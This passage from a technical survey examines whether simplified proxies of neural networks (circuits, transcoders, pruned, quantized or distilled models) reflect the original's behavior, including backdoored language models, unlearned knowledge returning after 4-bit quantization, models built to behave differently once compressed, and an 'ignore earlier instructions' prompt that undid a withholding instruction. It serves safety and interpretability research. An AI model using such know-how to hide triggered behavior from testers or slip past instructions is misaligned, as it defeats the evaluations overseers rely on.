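|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the recipient | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Object in a box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
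| Repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The box task supplied 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task. Counting each direction separately makes the results look a little better, since 172 of 272 transfers succeeded. Some of the 100 failures may be mild, because any shortfall beyond the noise counted as a failure.

Faithfulness sometimes fell sharply on new kinds of prompts. A circuit found using prompts that asked Qwen about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on such prompts but 0.27 on prompts about the eighth object. The circuits for neighboring positions shared 60–76% of their combined connections, while those for the first and eighth positions shared 41%.

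These prompts, such as a list with eight objects, are ordinary inputs for the original models and are off distribution only for the circuits. This makes the failures more troubling for anyone who uses a circuit as a proxy for the model.

### A second mechanism or a missing part?

Rai and colleagues think the models themselves use several mechanisms for one task. To show that a single circuit can hide this, they mixed two tasks that Llama handles differently. A circuit found on addition had a faithfulness score of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on the box task, while one found on the box task scored 0.60 there and 0.12 on addition. A circuit found on an equal mix of both scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. It was the same size as the others, and 98% of its connections appeared in at least one of them. High faithfulness therefore doesn't show that a circuit describes one mechanism.

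If Rai and colleagues are right, the first-object circuit may accurately describe how Qwen finds the first object, and the mistake would be to treat it as the circuit for the whole task. In a failed simplification, by contrast, the original model uses the same mechanism on the new inputs, but the simplified model lacks a part that the old inputs did not need. Friedman and colleagues' reduced attention heads failed this way when they lost the finer information about depth.

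Either problem will mislead someone who uses the circuit to predict the model's behavior. If the circuit is missing a part, it needs to be enlarged, but a second mechanism needs a circuit of its own.

The seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. Rai and colleagues sorted the prompts into groups by which connections mattered for each, without using the labels of the variants. This put the two variants into different groups in all seven cases. In four of them, the circuits from different groups also clearly covered different variants. (Random groups produced some such division in two of the seven.)

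The 86 one-way pairs are ambiguous. In one of them, a Llama circuit found mostly on sums of three numbers also worked on sums of two, but the circuit found on sums of two didn't work on sums of three. Llama may have an additional mechanism for the third number. Or it may use one mechanism for both kinds of sum, part of which is inactive when there are only two numbers, so the search discards that part.

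Averaging makes such omissions likely. Suppose one connection has an effect of 1.0 on 5% of the prompts and none on the rest, while another has an effect of 0.1 on all of them. The search ranks the second higher because its average effect is 0.1 and the first's is 0.05, even though the first may decide the answer on that 5% of prompts.

Two circuits can also look different but implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. The models had to copy a token from earlier in the prompt, and the sets of prompts used to extract the circuits differed in how common their tokens were. The circuits for rare tokens were larger and had different connections. But connections found only with one set of tokens also helped with the others, and a core shared by most of the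 circuits kept at least 99% of their performance in every model except the smallest.

To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow either of two rules, depending on a cue. The tests correctly separated the circuits for the two rules. Their results fit with those of Rai and colleagues, whose sequence task is also a kind of copying and transferred in all nine pairs. Unlike looking up an object in a long list, copying seems to rely on one mechanism that works across many inputs.

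### When faithfulness ranks circuits wrongly

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, found that the circuit with higher faithfulness can be the worse one even on familiar kinds of prompt. They compared pairs of equal-sized circuits by how often each gave the full model's answers on 100 unseen prompts, or, on one of the four tasks, how often it gave correct answers. Among circuits from four standard search methods, the worse circuit had the higher faithfulness in 13.2–24.4% of pairs, depending on the method.

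Some disagreement is to be expected because Geng and colleagues measured faithfulness mainly by the distance between the two models' probabilities. A small change in probability can flip a close answer, while a larger change can leave another answer the same. Many of the reversals were also small. When the team made circuits by editing published ones, the worse-performing circuit scored higher on faithfulness in 4.4–7.8% of pairs, and it performed only 1 to 4 points worse on average. With 100 prompts, some of these reversals could be due to chance.

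Other reversals were too large for that explanation. In one task, the model must complete a range of years with a later year. When Geng and colleagues set the missing signals to zero instead of taking them from another prompt, faithfulness ranked 53.4% of the pairs wrongly, up from 4.4%. The circuits it ranked higher in those pairs performed 25.5 points worse on average.

Geng and colleagues blame what they call *context distortion*. Replacing the signals outside a circuit changes the inputs to the components inside it, so they compute under conditions that never arise in the full model. A circuit can then outscore one that reproduces the model's behavior better, because the replacements affect it less. Restoring some of the full model's signals corrected 96 of 100 wrong rankings. Since the team selected those 100 cases, this shows that distortion can cause wrong rankings but not how often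 it does.

Makou and colleagues found another way that studies overrate circuits. Most studies keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, including many that the search rejected. This raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 points compared with keeping only the selected connections. Before asking whether a circuit holds on new prompts, a researcher should therefore check which connections the reported score includes.

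### Replacing layers with sparse features

A circuit made of attention heads and whole layers can still be hard to interpret because each component does many jobs. Sparse autoencoders break a layer's activations into more specific features, but they describe only what the activations contain at one point in the network. A *transcoder* imitates a feed-forward layer's computation, using a small number of active features to predict the layer's output from its input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that transcoders did at least as well as sparse autoencoders on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability in models with up to 1.4 billion weights.

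The replacement models in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) use *cross-layer transcoders*, whose features can write to every later feed-forward layer as well as their own. If x is the input at layer k, the features there take the values

aₖ = JumpReLU(Eₖx),

where Eₖ is a matrix of learned weights and JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. The predicted output of layer ℓ adds up the contributions from that layer and all earlier ones:

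ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k≤ℓ} D_{k→ℓ} aₖ.

The matrices D determine what each feature writes. Training minimizes the squared difference between ŷ and the original layer's output y, plus a penalty for having many active features.

Anthropic trained these transcoders on an 18-layer language model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest one for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with about 88 active per token, and an average reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest one for Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active per token, and an average reconstruction error of 21.7%.

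Such errors add up. When the team replaced all the feed-forward layers of the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on only 50% of test prompts. The test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on all text might well be higher. It also left out the original's mistakes, so it doesn't measure whether the replacement repeats them.

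The transcoders were trained on activations from the original network. In the replacement model, each later one receives activations that earlier transcoders have altered, so its input is off distribution even when the text is ordinary.

### An exact match on one prompt

To study a particular prompt, the team builds a *local* replacement model. This model adds an error term at each layer and token, equal to the original's output minus the transcoder's, and fixes the attention patterns and normalization factors at their values on that prompt. It then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

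But the match holds only for that prompt. Suppose a layer outputs 5.0 on one prompt and its transcoder outputs 4.4, so the error term is 0.6. On a second prompt, the layer outputs 3.0 and the transcoder 3.5. Adding the old error term gives 4.1, which is further from 3.0 than the transcoder's uncorrected output. Each new prompt needs a new error term, and computing it requires running the original model.

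The exact match is also no evidence that the explanation is right, since even a bad transcoder would match after the same correction. *Circuit Tracing* therefore tests the explanation by changing features and comparing the effects with those in the original model. The predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. Disturbing both the local model and the original gave results that pointed in similar directions one layer later (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew significantly over further layers.

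For unusual prompts, error terms can make up almost all of the graph. In one example, a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in a mixture of misspelled words and random capitals, and the model refused. Nearly all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the team couldn't trace where the refusal came from. They consider this unsurprising because the prompt was so unlike typical text. This is only one example, but it is worrying for anyone who hopes to use these graphs on disguised requests.

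### The right output by the wrong route

Even a transcoder with no error on its training data may compute the answer differently from the original layer. Olah (2025) built a small example in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*. The original layer takes the absolute value of each number in its input separately. The transcoder's training data repeated one input many times, with a 1 in each of the first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder developed a feature for that whole input, although the original layer treats it like any other. The sparsity penalty favors this shortcut because the penalty is smaller for one active feature than for three.

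In a simplified version, suppose the new feature has strength max(0, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and writes that value to each of the first three outputs. On (1, 1, 1) it correctly gives (1, 1, 1). On (1.5, 1.5, 0) the original gives (1.5, 1.5, 0), but the feature still gives (1, 1, 1). Olah's transcoder also had features for the separate inputs, so its errors would look different, and Olah didn't measure them. In this toy problem, training the transcoder to match how the original's outputs respond to small changes in the input largely removed the shortcut. Olah calls the results preliminary.

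*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes another kind of shortcut. In a toy network that combines logical conditions in several steps, a cross-layer transcoder could reproduce the behavior as a sum of one-step circuits. Its outputs match the network's, but the explanation leaves out the intermediate steps. Someone who relied on it would expect changing one of those steps to have no effect, when it might change the answer.

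In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared transcoders with a simpler replacement for the feed-forward layers of real language models. The simpler method kept only the most active neurons in each layer, about 50 per token, and passed the result through a trained linear map. Transcoders reconstructed the layers' outputs more accurately, but the simpler method kept the model's predictions closer to the original's. So some of the transcoders' gain in reconstruction makes no difference to the predictions.

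They also found that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons. These copies made up over half of the feature activity in late layers. They were also nearly the only features to recur when the team retrained a transcoder from a different random seed, and the only ones whose response to small changes matched the original layer's. But the other features capture things that neurons miss. On a set of common two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase 75.6% of the time, while the best neuron almost never did.

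Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test for distribution shift, but the dependence on the seed is a bad sign. If two transcoders reconstruct the same layer about equally well with different features, the data do not determine which account is right, and the two may diverge on new inputs. D'Amour and colleagues found that identically trained image classifiers diverged in this way.

### Probes on sparse features

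The most direct evidence about sparse features under distribution shift comes from Google DeepMind. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful requests by training *probes*, which are simple classifiers, on the activations of a 9-billion-weight Gemma model. They expected a probe that used only a few sparse features to generalize better to new kinds of request than an ordinary linear probe, which can use everything in the activations and so can learn accidental patterns.

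The probes were trained on about 4,000 prompts, some containing jailbreaks. The shifted test used other collections of prompts and jailbreaks that were not in the training data. It also included harmless tasks built around harmful text, such as listing synonyms for the text's key words.

The result was the opposite of what they expected. The ordinary probe ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one essentially every time on familiar prompts and about 99.9% of the time on shifted ones. Probes using a single sparse feature couldn't fit the training data. Probes using about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on shifted ones.

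The team then trained ordinary probes on the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations to measure how much of the relevant information survives. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, these probes scored 0.0018 lower than probes on the real activations for familiar test prompts and 0.048 lower for shifted ones. The drop was about 27 times as large under the shift, so testing only on familiar prompts would have made it look negligible.

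Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is somewhat unfair to sparse features. They had used those features to find accidental differences between the harmful and harmless prompts (for example, only the harmless ones contained questions) and had removed these differences before training, which helped the ordinary probes. They also note that "harmful intent" may be too fuzzy a concept to correspond to a few features in any model.

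Other tests gave more mixed results. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) trained probes to tell whether a question was answerable, then tested them on four other datasets. Sparse features transferred well to some datasets and badly to others, but so did ordinary probes. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues covered many more tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, including some with a distribution shift. Sparse features occasionally beat standard methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of those methods brought no consistent gain. These results count against the hope that being readable would make sparse features more robust, though they don't show that sparse features are always worse under shift.

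### What defenders can reasonably claim

Defenders of these methods can reply that one circuit need not cover every input, and that a circuit meant to explain a single prompt isn't refuted when it fails on another. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces a separate circuit for each prompt. When the task was to name a recipient, the circuits fell into clear groups by the form of the prompt. GPT-2's circuits depended strongly on which of the two people came first, while Pythia's depended more on the surface wording.

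This kind of analysis can also explain a mistake. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) replaced both the feed-forward and the attention layers of Leela Chess Zero with sparse versions. In one position, White could checkmate in one move, but the network gave that move a probability of only 28.8% and another move 35.8%. They traced the error to features that overweighted defending a pawn, and changing features in the original network supported this explanation. An average over thousands of positions would probably not have revealed this mistake.

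The reply works, but it means that an explanation of one prompt can't be used to predict what the original model will do on the next, and making a new explanation requires running the original again. Huang and colleagues' method had the same limit. Such explanations are adequate for investigating a failure that has already happened, but they are of little help in finding new failures.

Intervening on the original network is a stronger defense because it tests the explanation directly. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, rank claims about features by the evidence they need, and the strongest claims require changing the feature and measuring the effect on behavior. They cite a study that supports this standard, in which sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several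 common tests. However, an intervention on familiar prompts confirms the explanation only for those prompts.

Broader training data should also help, and *Circuit Tracing* relies partly on it, but Smith and colleagues' results suggest that the benefit is limited. The original sparse autoencoders had learned from activations on ordinary text. Further training on chat data closed about half the gap between single-feature probes and ordinary ones, but reduced the loss from reconstruction under the shift only from 0.048 to 0.039. For circuits, repeating the search may also help. Makou and colleagues recommend keeping only the connections that most searches select, and *Certified Circuits* (2026) finds that a related approach produces circuits that change less when researchers repeat the search on shifted images.

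The number of active sparse features could help flag inputs on which an explanation deserves less trust. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) added more and more typos to exam questions, and as the language models' scores fell, the number of active features rose. The rise doesn't clearly show that the models use more concepts, because the typos are also off distribution for the sparse autoencoder, which may just need more features to describe activations that were rare in its training data.

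### Testing for a second mechanism

When a circuit fails on new inputs, the full model may have switched to another mechanism, or the circuit may lack a part. Much of the dispute over circuits is about which explanation is right. Researchers could find out by running the old circuit alone on the shifted prompts, as usual, and also removing it from the full model to see whether the model still answers as before.

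| Circuit alone gives the original's answers | Original keeps its answers without the circuit | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The circuit still holds |
| No | No | The original still needs the circuit, but the circuit lacks a part |
| No | Yes | The original uses another mechanism |
| Yes | Yes | The original has more than one mechanism that can do the job |

The second column needs a control. Across six tasks and five models, Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found that removing a different task's circuit often hurt accuracy about as much as removing the task's own circuit, at least for circuits made of attention heads and whole feed-forward layers. The researchers should therefore also remove a circuit of the same size that belongs to another task. If that does equal damage, the test doesn't show which mechanism the original uses. Li and Subramani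 found that circuits made of individual neurons were more specific to their tasks but varied more within a task, so the test is worth running at both levels.

A new circuit with the same number of connections, found on the shifted prompts, would show how well any circuit of that size can do on them. A second circuit found on the original prompts would show how much the results vary between searches. The score should be agreement with the original model on each prompt, with a separate figure for the prompts that the model gets wrong.

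The shifted prompts should include some on which the proposed explanation predicts a different answer from the correct one. According to the standard account, for example, GPT-2 names the recipient by detecting the repeated name and suppressing it. One test prompt in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) adds two short sentences about Mary before John gives the drink away, so Mary's name appears three times and John's twice. An algorithm that suppresses the most repeated name would answer "John". If GPT-2 still answers "Mary", the account is wrong or incomplete for such prompts, even if the circuit was faithful on the prompts used to find it.

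For replacement models, the researchers would train the transcoders once, then run the replacement with them unchanged and without error terms on typos, other languages and disguised requests. They would compare its answers with the original model's, then repeat the test using transcoders trained on those kinds of text. If the second set did much better, narrow training data would be the main problem. If both did badly, the problem would more likely be the sparse approximation itself, which more data of the same kind would not fix. The comparison should also include the neuron-based replacement that Shabalin and Piotrowski tested, since nobody yet knows whether its advantage on ordinary text holds on these other kinds of text.

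## Whether rarely triggered and suppressed behavior survives simplification

Most of the changes described so far can be found by running both models on the right inputs and comparing their answers, but for some behavior nobody knows the right inputs. A *backdoor* is behavior planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd word or a sticker on a road sign. Suppressed behavior is behavior the original model no longer shows because further training taught it not to, although the weights may still contain most of what produced it. The main example here is *unlearning*, further training meant to remove particular knowledge.

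Ordinary test inputs elicit neither rarely triggered nor suppressed behavior, so test scores can stay the same when simplification removes a backdoor or brings back suppressed knowledge. Comparing the original and simplified models' answers one by one helps little. If the two models agree on all of 10,000 test inputs, a tester can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than about 0.03% of inputs from the same distribution. But if a trigger appears in one input in a million, a test set of that size has only about a 1% chance of containing it.

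In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built roughly 800 language models with backdoors and compared them with clean models fine-tuned on the same data without the poisoned examples. The backdoored models' average accuracy on four standard tests was within about 2.5% of the clean models'. Scores on one of the four, a test of truthfulness, differed by up to 10%. That difference could be a warning sign, but only to someone who has a clean version for comparison.

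Searching for the trigger is also unreliable. Hughes and colleagues tested about 24,000 random tokens plus the real trigger on each model and ranked the candidates by how often they produced the bad behavior. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases. In practice, a tester could not be sure that the list included the trigger.

### Pruning away a backdoor

Pruning was one of the early defenses against backdoors. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) tested it on three backdoored networks. A face recognition network identified anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as one chosen person. A network that recognized spoken digits gave the next digit up when the recording contained a certain noise. A road sign classifier misread signs with a sticky note on them.

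Liu and colleagues based their defense on an earlier finding that triggers activate neurons that are otherwise idle, so a defender might find those neurons without knowing the trigger. They ran clean inputs through each network, recorded the average activity of every neuron in the last convolutional layer, and removed the least active neurons first. They stopped once accuracy on clean inputs had dropped by more than 4%.

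The results fell roughly into three phases. The first neurons removed were inactive on both clean and triggered inputs, so removing them changed nothing. The next were active only when the trigger was present, and removing them disabled the backdoor but left clean accuracy almost unchanged. The last were needed to classify clean inputs, so clean accuracy began to fall as they were removed.

When pruning stopped, the attack's success rate had fallen from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for spoken digits, and from 98% to 35% for road signs. Liu and colleagues call the pruned networks immune, which overstates the result for road signs.

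In each network, the backdoor failed rather suddenly, after pruning removed between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons. A copy with half the layer's neurons removed would therefore have kept its backdoor, while a copy pruned just past the threshold would have lost most of it. Both would have had about the same accuracy on clean inputs. The defender can't tell which copy is which, because finding the threshold requires the trigger.

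Pruning for efficiency could also remove a backdoor by accident. If the calibration text never contains the trigger, a pruning method that relies on that text may well drop the backdoor's weights because their inputs stay near zero.

### Backdoors that share neurons with normal work

Liu and colleagues showed that pruning can fail as a defense by building a backdoor that used the same neurons as normal inputs, which pruning alone did not remove. They therefore added a short round of training on clean data after pruning and called the combination fine-pruning. It weakened or removed the backdoors they tested, in some cases reducing the attack's success rate to 0% while lowering accuracy on clean data by 0.4%.

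Riaño, Picek and colleagues reported in *Temporal Poisoning* (July 2026) that a backdoor can survive pruning even when the attacker has not designed it to. They studied spiking networks, whose neurons communicate through brief pulses, on three datasets with two network designs each. As in 2018, they removed the neurons that were least active on clean inputs until clean accuracy had fallen by about 4 points. The attack's success rate did not change in three of the six cases. It fell by 12, 25 and 28 points in the others, but the results varied so much between runs that these drops may be due to chance.

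Riaño and colleagues explain that the network learned the trigger with neurons that clean inputs already used, so there were no idle neurons to remove. That is plausible, but they inferred it from the failure of pruning and did not count the shared neurons. They also point to the fact that their attack altered only the training data, not the weights. This can't be the whole explanation, because the 2018 networks learned their backdoors from poisoned data too. The result may not carry over to ordinary networks. They also left out the retraining that completes fine-pruning.

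Hughes and colleagues found both outcomes in language models. They pruned their backdoored models in five ways, expecting backdoors to occupy a small part of the network and general ability to be spread more widely. This seemed right for a backdoor that stops a model from refusing harmful requests. Removing half of the attention heads reduced the attack's success rate from about 21% to 10%, and removing half of the feed-forward layers reduced it to about 7%. The models kept about 75% of their score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

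At 50% pruning, a backdoor that makes a model's answers strongly negative in tone weakened about as much as general ability did. Its success rate fell from 46% to about 26%, while the MMLU score fell from 0.58 to about 0.44. Guessing on MMLU gives about 0.25, so the models kept a little under 60% of both their above-chance score and the backdoor's success rate. By the same measure, the refusal backdoor declined only slightly faster than general ability when attention heads were removed, but clearly faster when feed-forward layers were removed. Part of this faster decline may arise because a damaged model is worse at writing a usable answer to a harmful request, with or without a backdoor.

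At 90% pruning, the rate of negative answers rose again, to 61–81%, although the MMLU score had fallen to chance. Hughes and colleagues interpret this as a backdoor that persists and sometimes grows stronger. The language model they used as a judge may instead have mistaken broken text for negative text. The rate of negative answers on prompts without the trigger would help show which explanation is right.

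A pruned proxy can therefore look clean when the original is not. This depends on which neurons the backdoor uses, the pruning rule, and how many weights it removes. Without the trigger, nobody can work out beforehand which neurons the backdoor uses, so a clean result could mean that the original had no backdoor or that pruning removed it. A backdoor in the proxy is better evidence about the original, since pruning is unlikely to create an organized response to a trigger.

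### Knowledge that returns at 4 bits

Simplification can also bring back behavior that the original network no longer shows. Kaya found that ordinary quantization can weaken or strengthen refusal, but the clearest cases come from unlearning.

In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied several unlearning methods to language models that had memorized the Harry Potter novels or a set of BBC news articles. Most of these methods train the model to make the unwanted text less likely, while a second term in the objective protects other knowledge. The researchers measured what remained by giving the model the opening of a passage and scoring how closely its continuation matched the real one.

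The table shows this recall score for the novels, using the unlearning method with the most striking result. The last row is for a model that was never trained on the novels.

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| After unlearning | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Trained without the novels | 14.3 | not given | 13.6 |

At full precision, the unlearned model kept 13% of the original's recall. When both models were quantized to 4 bits, it had about 89% of the original's recall. Comparing both at 4 bits is fairer because rounding damages the original too. Across the methods that protect other knowledge, the average rose from 21% to 83%. The bottom row is a control, a model that had never seen the novels. Quantization did not enable it to recall them, so the unlearned model must still have contained them in some form.

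A developer who checked only general quality would have been pleased with the 4-bit version. Its score on questions about related material it was supposed to keep rose from 33.7 to 51.3, just above the quantized original's 50.5. Unlearning had damaged this knowledge along with the knowledge it was meant to remove, and quantization restored both.

GPTQ and AWQ gave almost the same results as plain rounding on the news articles. Neither method is set up to preserve the forgetting if its calibration text doesn't cover the forgotten subject. Unlearning without the term that protects other knowledge sometimes survived quantization, but only because it had ruined the model. One such version scored zero on both the forgotten novels and the material it was meant to keep.

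In these cases, the suppressed behavior returned by accident. People have also deliberately built models that behave differently once compressed, so a safety test of the full-precision model does not establish how the compressed version will behave.

### Small updates on a coarse grid

Zhang and colleagues argue that quantization can undo unlearning because the weight updates are small. Developers usually unlearn with a very low learning rate to avoid damaging the rest of the model, so the new weights stay close to the old ones. Quantization then rounds many old and new weights to the same value, so the quantized unlearned model ends up close to the quantized original.

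Suppose a 4-bit grid has a step of 0.1 and unlearning raises every weight by 0.02. A weight of 0.01 becomes 0.03, and both round to 0. A weight of 0.04 rounds to 0, but after unlearning it is 0.06, which rounds to 0.1. The rounded value changes only if the weight started less than 0.02 below a rounding boundary. The boundaries are 0.1 apart, so about one weight in five changes if the weights are evenly spread. At 8 bits, the same range has 16 times as many steps, each about 0.006 wide. An update of 0.02 then spans more than three steps, so it changes the rounded value of every weight.

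In the example, an update changes a rounded weight whenever it crosses a rounding boundary, even if the update is smaller than the step, although Zhang and colleagues state that it has to exceed the step. The weights that cross move by 0.1, five times the intended amount, which keeps the average change at 0.02. Rounding has replaced many small changes with a few large ones, so the model may not forget in the same way.

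Real updates are far smaller than 0.02. *QUAIL* (Mishra and Mehreen, 2026) measured them in a 7-billion-weight Llama model after unlearning on the news articles. The average change was 0.00003, and 83% of the weights did not change. With a 4-bit step of 0.268, at least 99.9% of the weights rounded to the same value as before unlearning. Practical formats set a separate, finer step for each small group of weights, so the share in those formats is probably a little lower.

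However, about 99% of the weights also rounded to the same value at 8 bits, where unlearning usually holds. When Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of unlearning on the same articles, recall stayed at 0.0 at 8 bits but rose to 25.0 at 4 bits. If matching values were enough to bring the text back, much of it should have returned at 8 bits too.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*. They argue that unlearning settles in a narrow region of weight space, where the forgetting holds only if the weights barely change, while the knowledge the model is meant to keep occupies a broader region. Rounding the weights to 4 bits can then undo the forgetting without damaging the retained knowledge, while rounding to 8 bits changes the weights too little to affect either. Their plots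 of the loss around one unlearned model show this contrast.

Researchers could separate the two explanations with Kaya's controls, by adding shuffled 4-bit rounding errors to the unlearned weights at full precision. Shuffled errors disturb the model about as much as real rounding but do not pull each weight back toward its old value. If the forgotten text still returned, the forgetting would be fragile. If it returned only with the real errors, the pull toward the old values would be the cause.

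### Making the removal survive rounding

Zhang and colleagues proposed an early remedy called SURE, which uses a higher learning rate but updates only the parts of the network most involved in producing the unwanted text. Wang and colleagues temporarily round the most sensitive weights during unlearning, so the model learns to forget with the rounding error already present. The table compares the two methods on the novels, with every model at 4 bits.

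| Model at 4 bits | Recall of the novels | Questions on material to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.3 | 50.5 |
| Unlearned, no remedy | 75.6 | 51.3 |
| Unlearned with SURE | 16.4 | 35.5 |
| Unlearned with temporary rounding | 6.2 | 32.2 |
| Trained without the novels | 13.6 | 62.0 |

Both remedies kept most of the unlearned material from returning after quantization. On the material the model was meant to keep, both scored well below the quantized model without a remedy, but close to the 33.7 that the unlearned model scored before quantization. Most of the damage therefore came from unlearning, not the remedies. With temporary rounding, the recall of 6.2 is also lower than that of a model that had never seen the novels, so this remedy may suppress more than it should.

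The gains on the news articles were smaller, partly because there was less room for improvement. Recall at 4 bits was 33.8 without a remedy, 19.3 with SURE and 20.9 with temporary rounding, while a model trained without the articles scored 18.5. When Wang and colleagues also restricted the updates to selected layers and tested GPTQ and AWQ, recall fell from about 33 to between 23 and 26.

SURE can harm a model when used with other unlearning methods. In one combination, a score for factual knowledge fell from 6.7 to zero and a score for truthfulness fell from 35.1 to 0.2. Mishra and Mehreen's remedy, which tries to push the model's outputs further from the original's, made almost no difference at 4 bits, despite the claim in their abstract. Its best recall score was 24.2, compared with 24.4 without it.

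Even without a remedy, how much returns depends on the unlearning method and on how researchers test for it. After another method that Zhang and colleagues tried on the novels, quantizing the model to 4 bits restored knowledge of the novels without restoring much of their wording. The score on questions about the novels rose from 2.9 at full precision to 33.7 at 4 bits, close to the 36.8 of the quantized original. Recall of their wording rose from 0.0 to 17.9, not far above the 13.6 of the model trained without the novels.

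### Distilling a model after unlearning

Distillation can make the removal more durable because a new student copies its teacher's outputs but not its weights. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, using small models they had trained themselves. One had learned English and Korean and was supposed to forget Korean. Another was supposed to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. To find out what remained, they retrained each model on the forgotten material and measured how quickly the ability returned.

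In their first experiment, they trained two students to match the outputs of an ideal teacher that had never seen the forgotten material. One student was the original network, which still had the unwanted ability, and the other started from random weights. Both came to match the teacher almost perfectly, including on the forgotten material. But when they were then trained on that material, the original network regained the ability quickly, while the student that started from random weights took about as long as the teacher to learn it.

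This is a more serious problem for proxies than any mismatch in answers. The two students gave nearly the same outputs, even on the subject in question, but a little training restored the ability more easily in one than in the other. If a fresh student is hard to retrain on Korean, that is no evidence that the network it imitates would also be hard to retrain.

Lee and colleagues then replaced the ideal teacher with models that had undergone ordinary unlearning. New students trained to imitate these models relearned the unwanted skills much more slowly than the models themselves did, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The benefit was smaller when the unlearning had gone badly. In arithmetic, one teacher kept only 62% accuracy on the wanted problems and still got 6.8% of the unwanted ones right, and its student resisted relearning less than the others.

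Training a fresh student is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned network and repairing it by distillation. The student starts at

θ = (1 − α)θ_U + αβN,

where θ_U is the unlearned network's weights, N is random noise, β sets the strength of the noise and α runs from 0 (the unlearned network itself) to 1 (noise alone). Stanton and colleagues used a similar blend to make students more faithful to their teachers. Here the aim is to move far enough from the teacher's weights to leave the hidden ability behind. Raising α slowed relearning but made the repair take longer. At its strongest, the method matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the computation. The developer had to label only 0.01% of the training data.

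Results were weaker on a more realistic task. Lee and colleagues applied a mild version of the method to a 2-billion-weight Gemma model to remove knowledge related to biological and cyber weapons. This slowed relearning but lowered the model's MMLU score by 4.88% on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they trained the student too little, since they used text equal to only 0.015% of the original training data.

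Starting from fresh weights seems to protect the student from inheriting its teacher's suppressed behavior. A student that starts from its teacher's weights can pick up the teacher's traits even from unrelated data, as the studies of subliminal learning found. Fresh weights should also help prevent quantization from bringing suppressed behavior back, because there is no original model with nearby weights that rounding could restore, but relearning tests do not show this directly.

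*DUET* (2026) describes a simpler case, in which the teacher was an ordinary language model instructed before every question to withhold what it knew about Harry Potter. The instruction reduced the model's score on 500 questions from 39.99 to 4.52, but the score rose to 37.62 when the user told the model to ignore earlier instructions. A student distilled from this teacher scored 5.98, and only 7.27 when given the same prompt. This test is easy for the student, which has no instruction to ignore, and does not measure how quickly further training would restore the knowledge.

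## What a simplified model can show about the safety of the original

Pruning can remove a backdoor that the original still has, and rounding the weights can bring back knowledge that the original no longer shows. A test of one model is therefore evidence about the other only if there is a limit on how often the two can differ. Researchers have proved several such limits, but each holds only for certain inputs and certain kinds of difference.

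### How far a test result carries

Suppose a tester runs both models on 3,000 inputs and they agree on every one. If the true disagreement rate were d, the chance of seeing no disagreement would be (1 − d)³⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when d is about 0.1%. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the models disagree on less than about 0.1% of inputs from the same distribution.

To extend this to a new distribution, let p(x) be the probability of input x in the test and q(x) its probability in use. Let D(x) be 1 if the models disagree on x and 0 if they agree. The disagreement rate in use is

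Σ q(x)D(x) = Σ [q(x)/p(x)] · p(x)D(x) ≤ w · Σ p(x)D(x),

where w is the largest value of q(x)/p(x). In words, the disagreement rate in use is at most w times the rate in the test. The correct labels don't appear anywhere in the formula, so the bound holds even if the right answers change along with the inputs.

The bound is useful for mild shifts. If 1% of the test photographs and 20% of the winter photographs are foggy, but foggy photographs are otherwise alike in both sets, then w is 20 and the limit rises from 0.1% to 2%.

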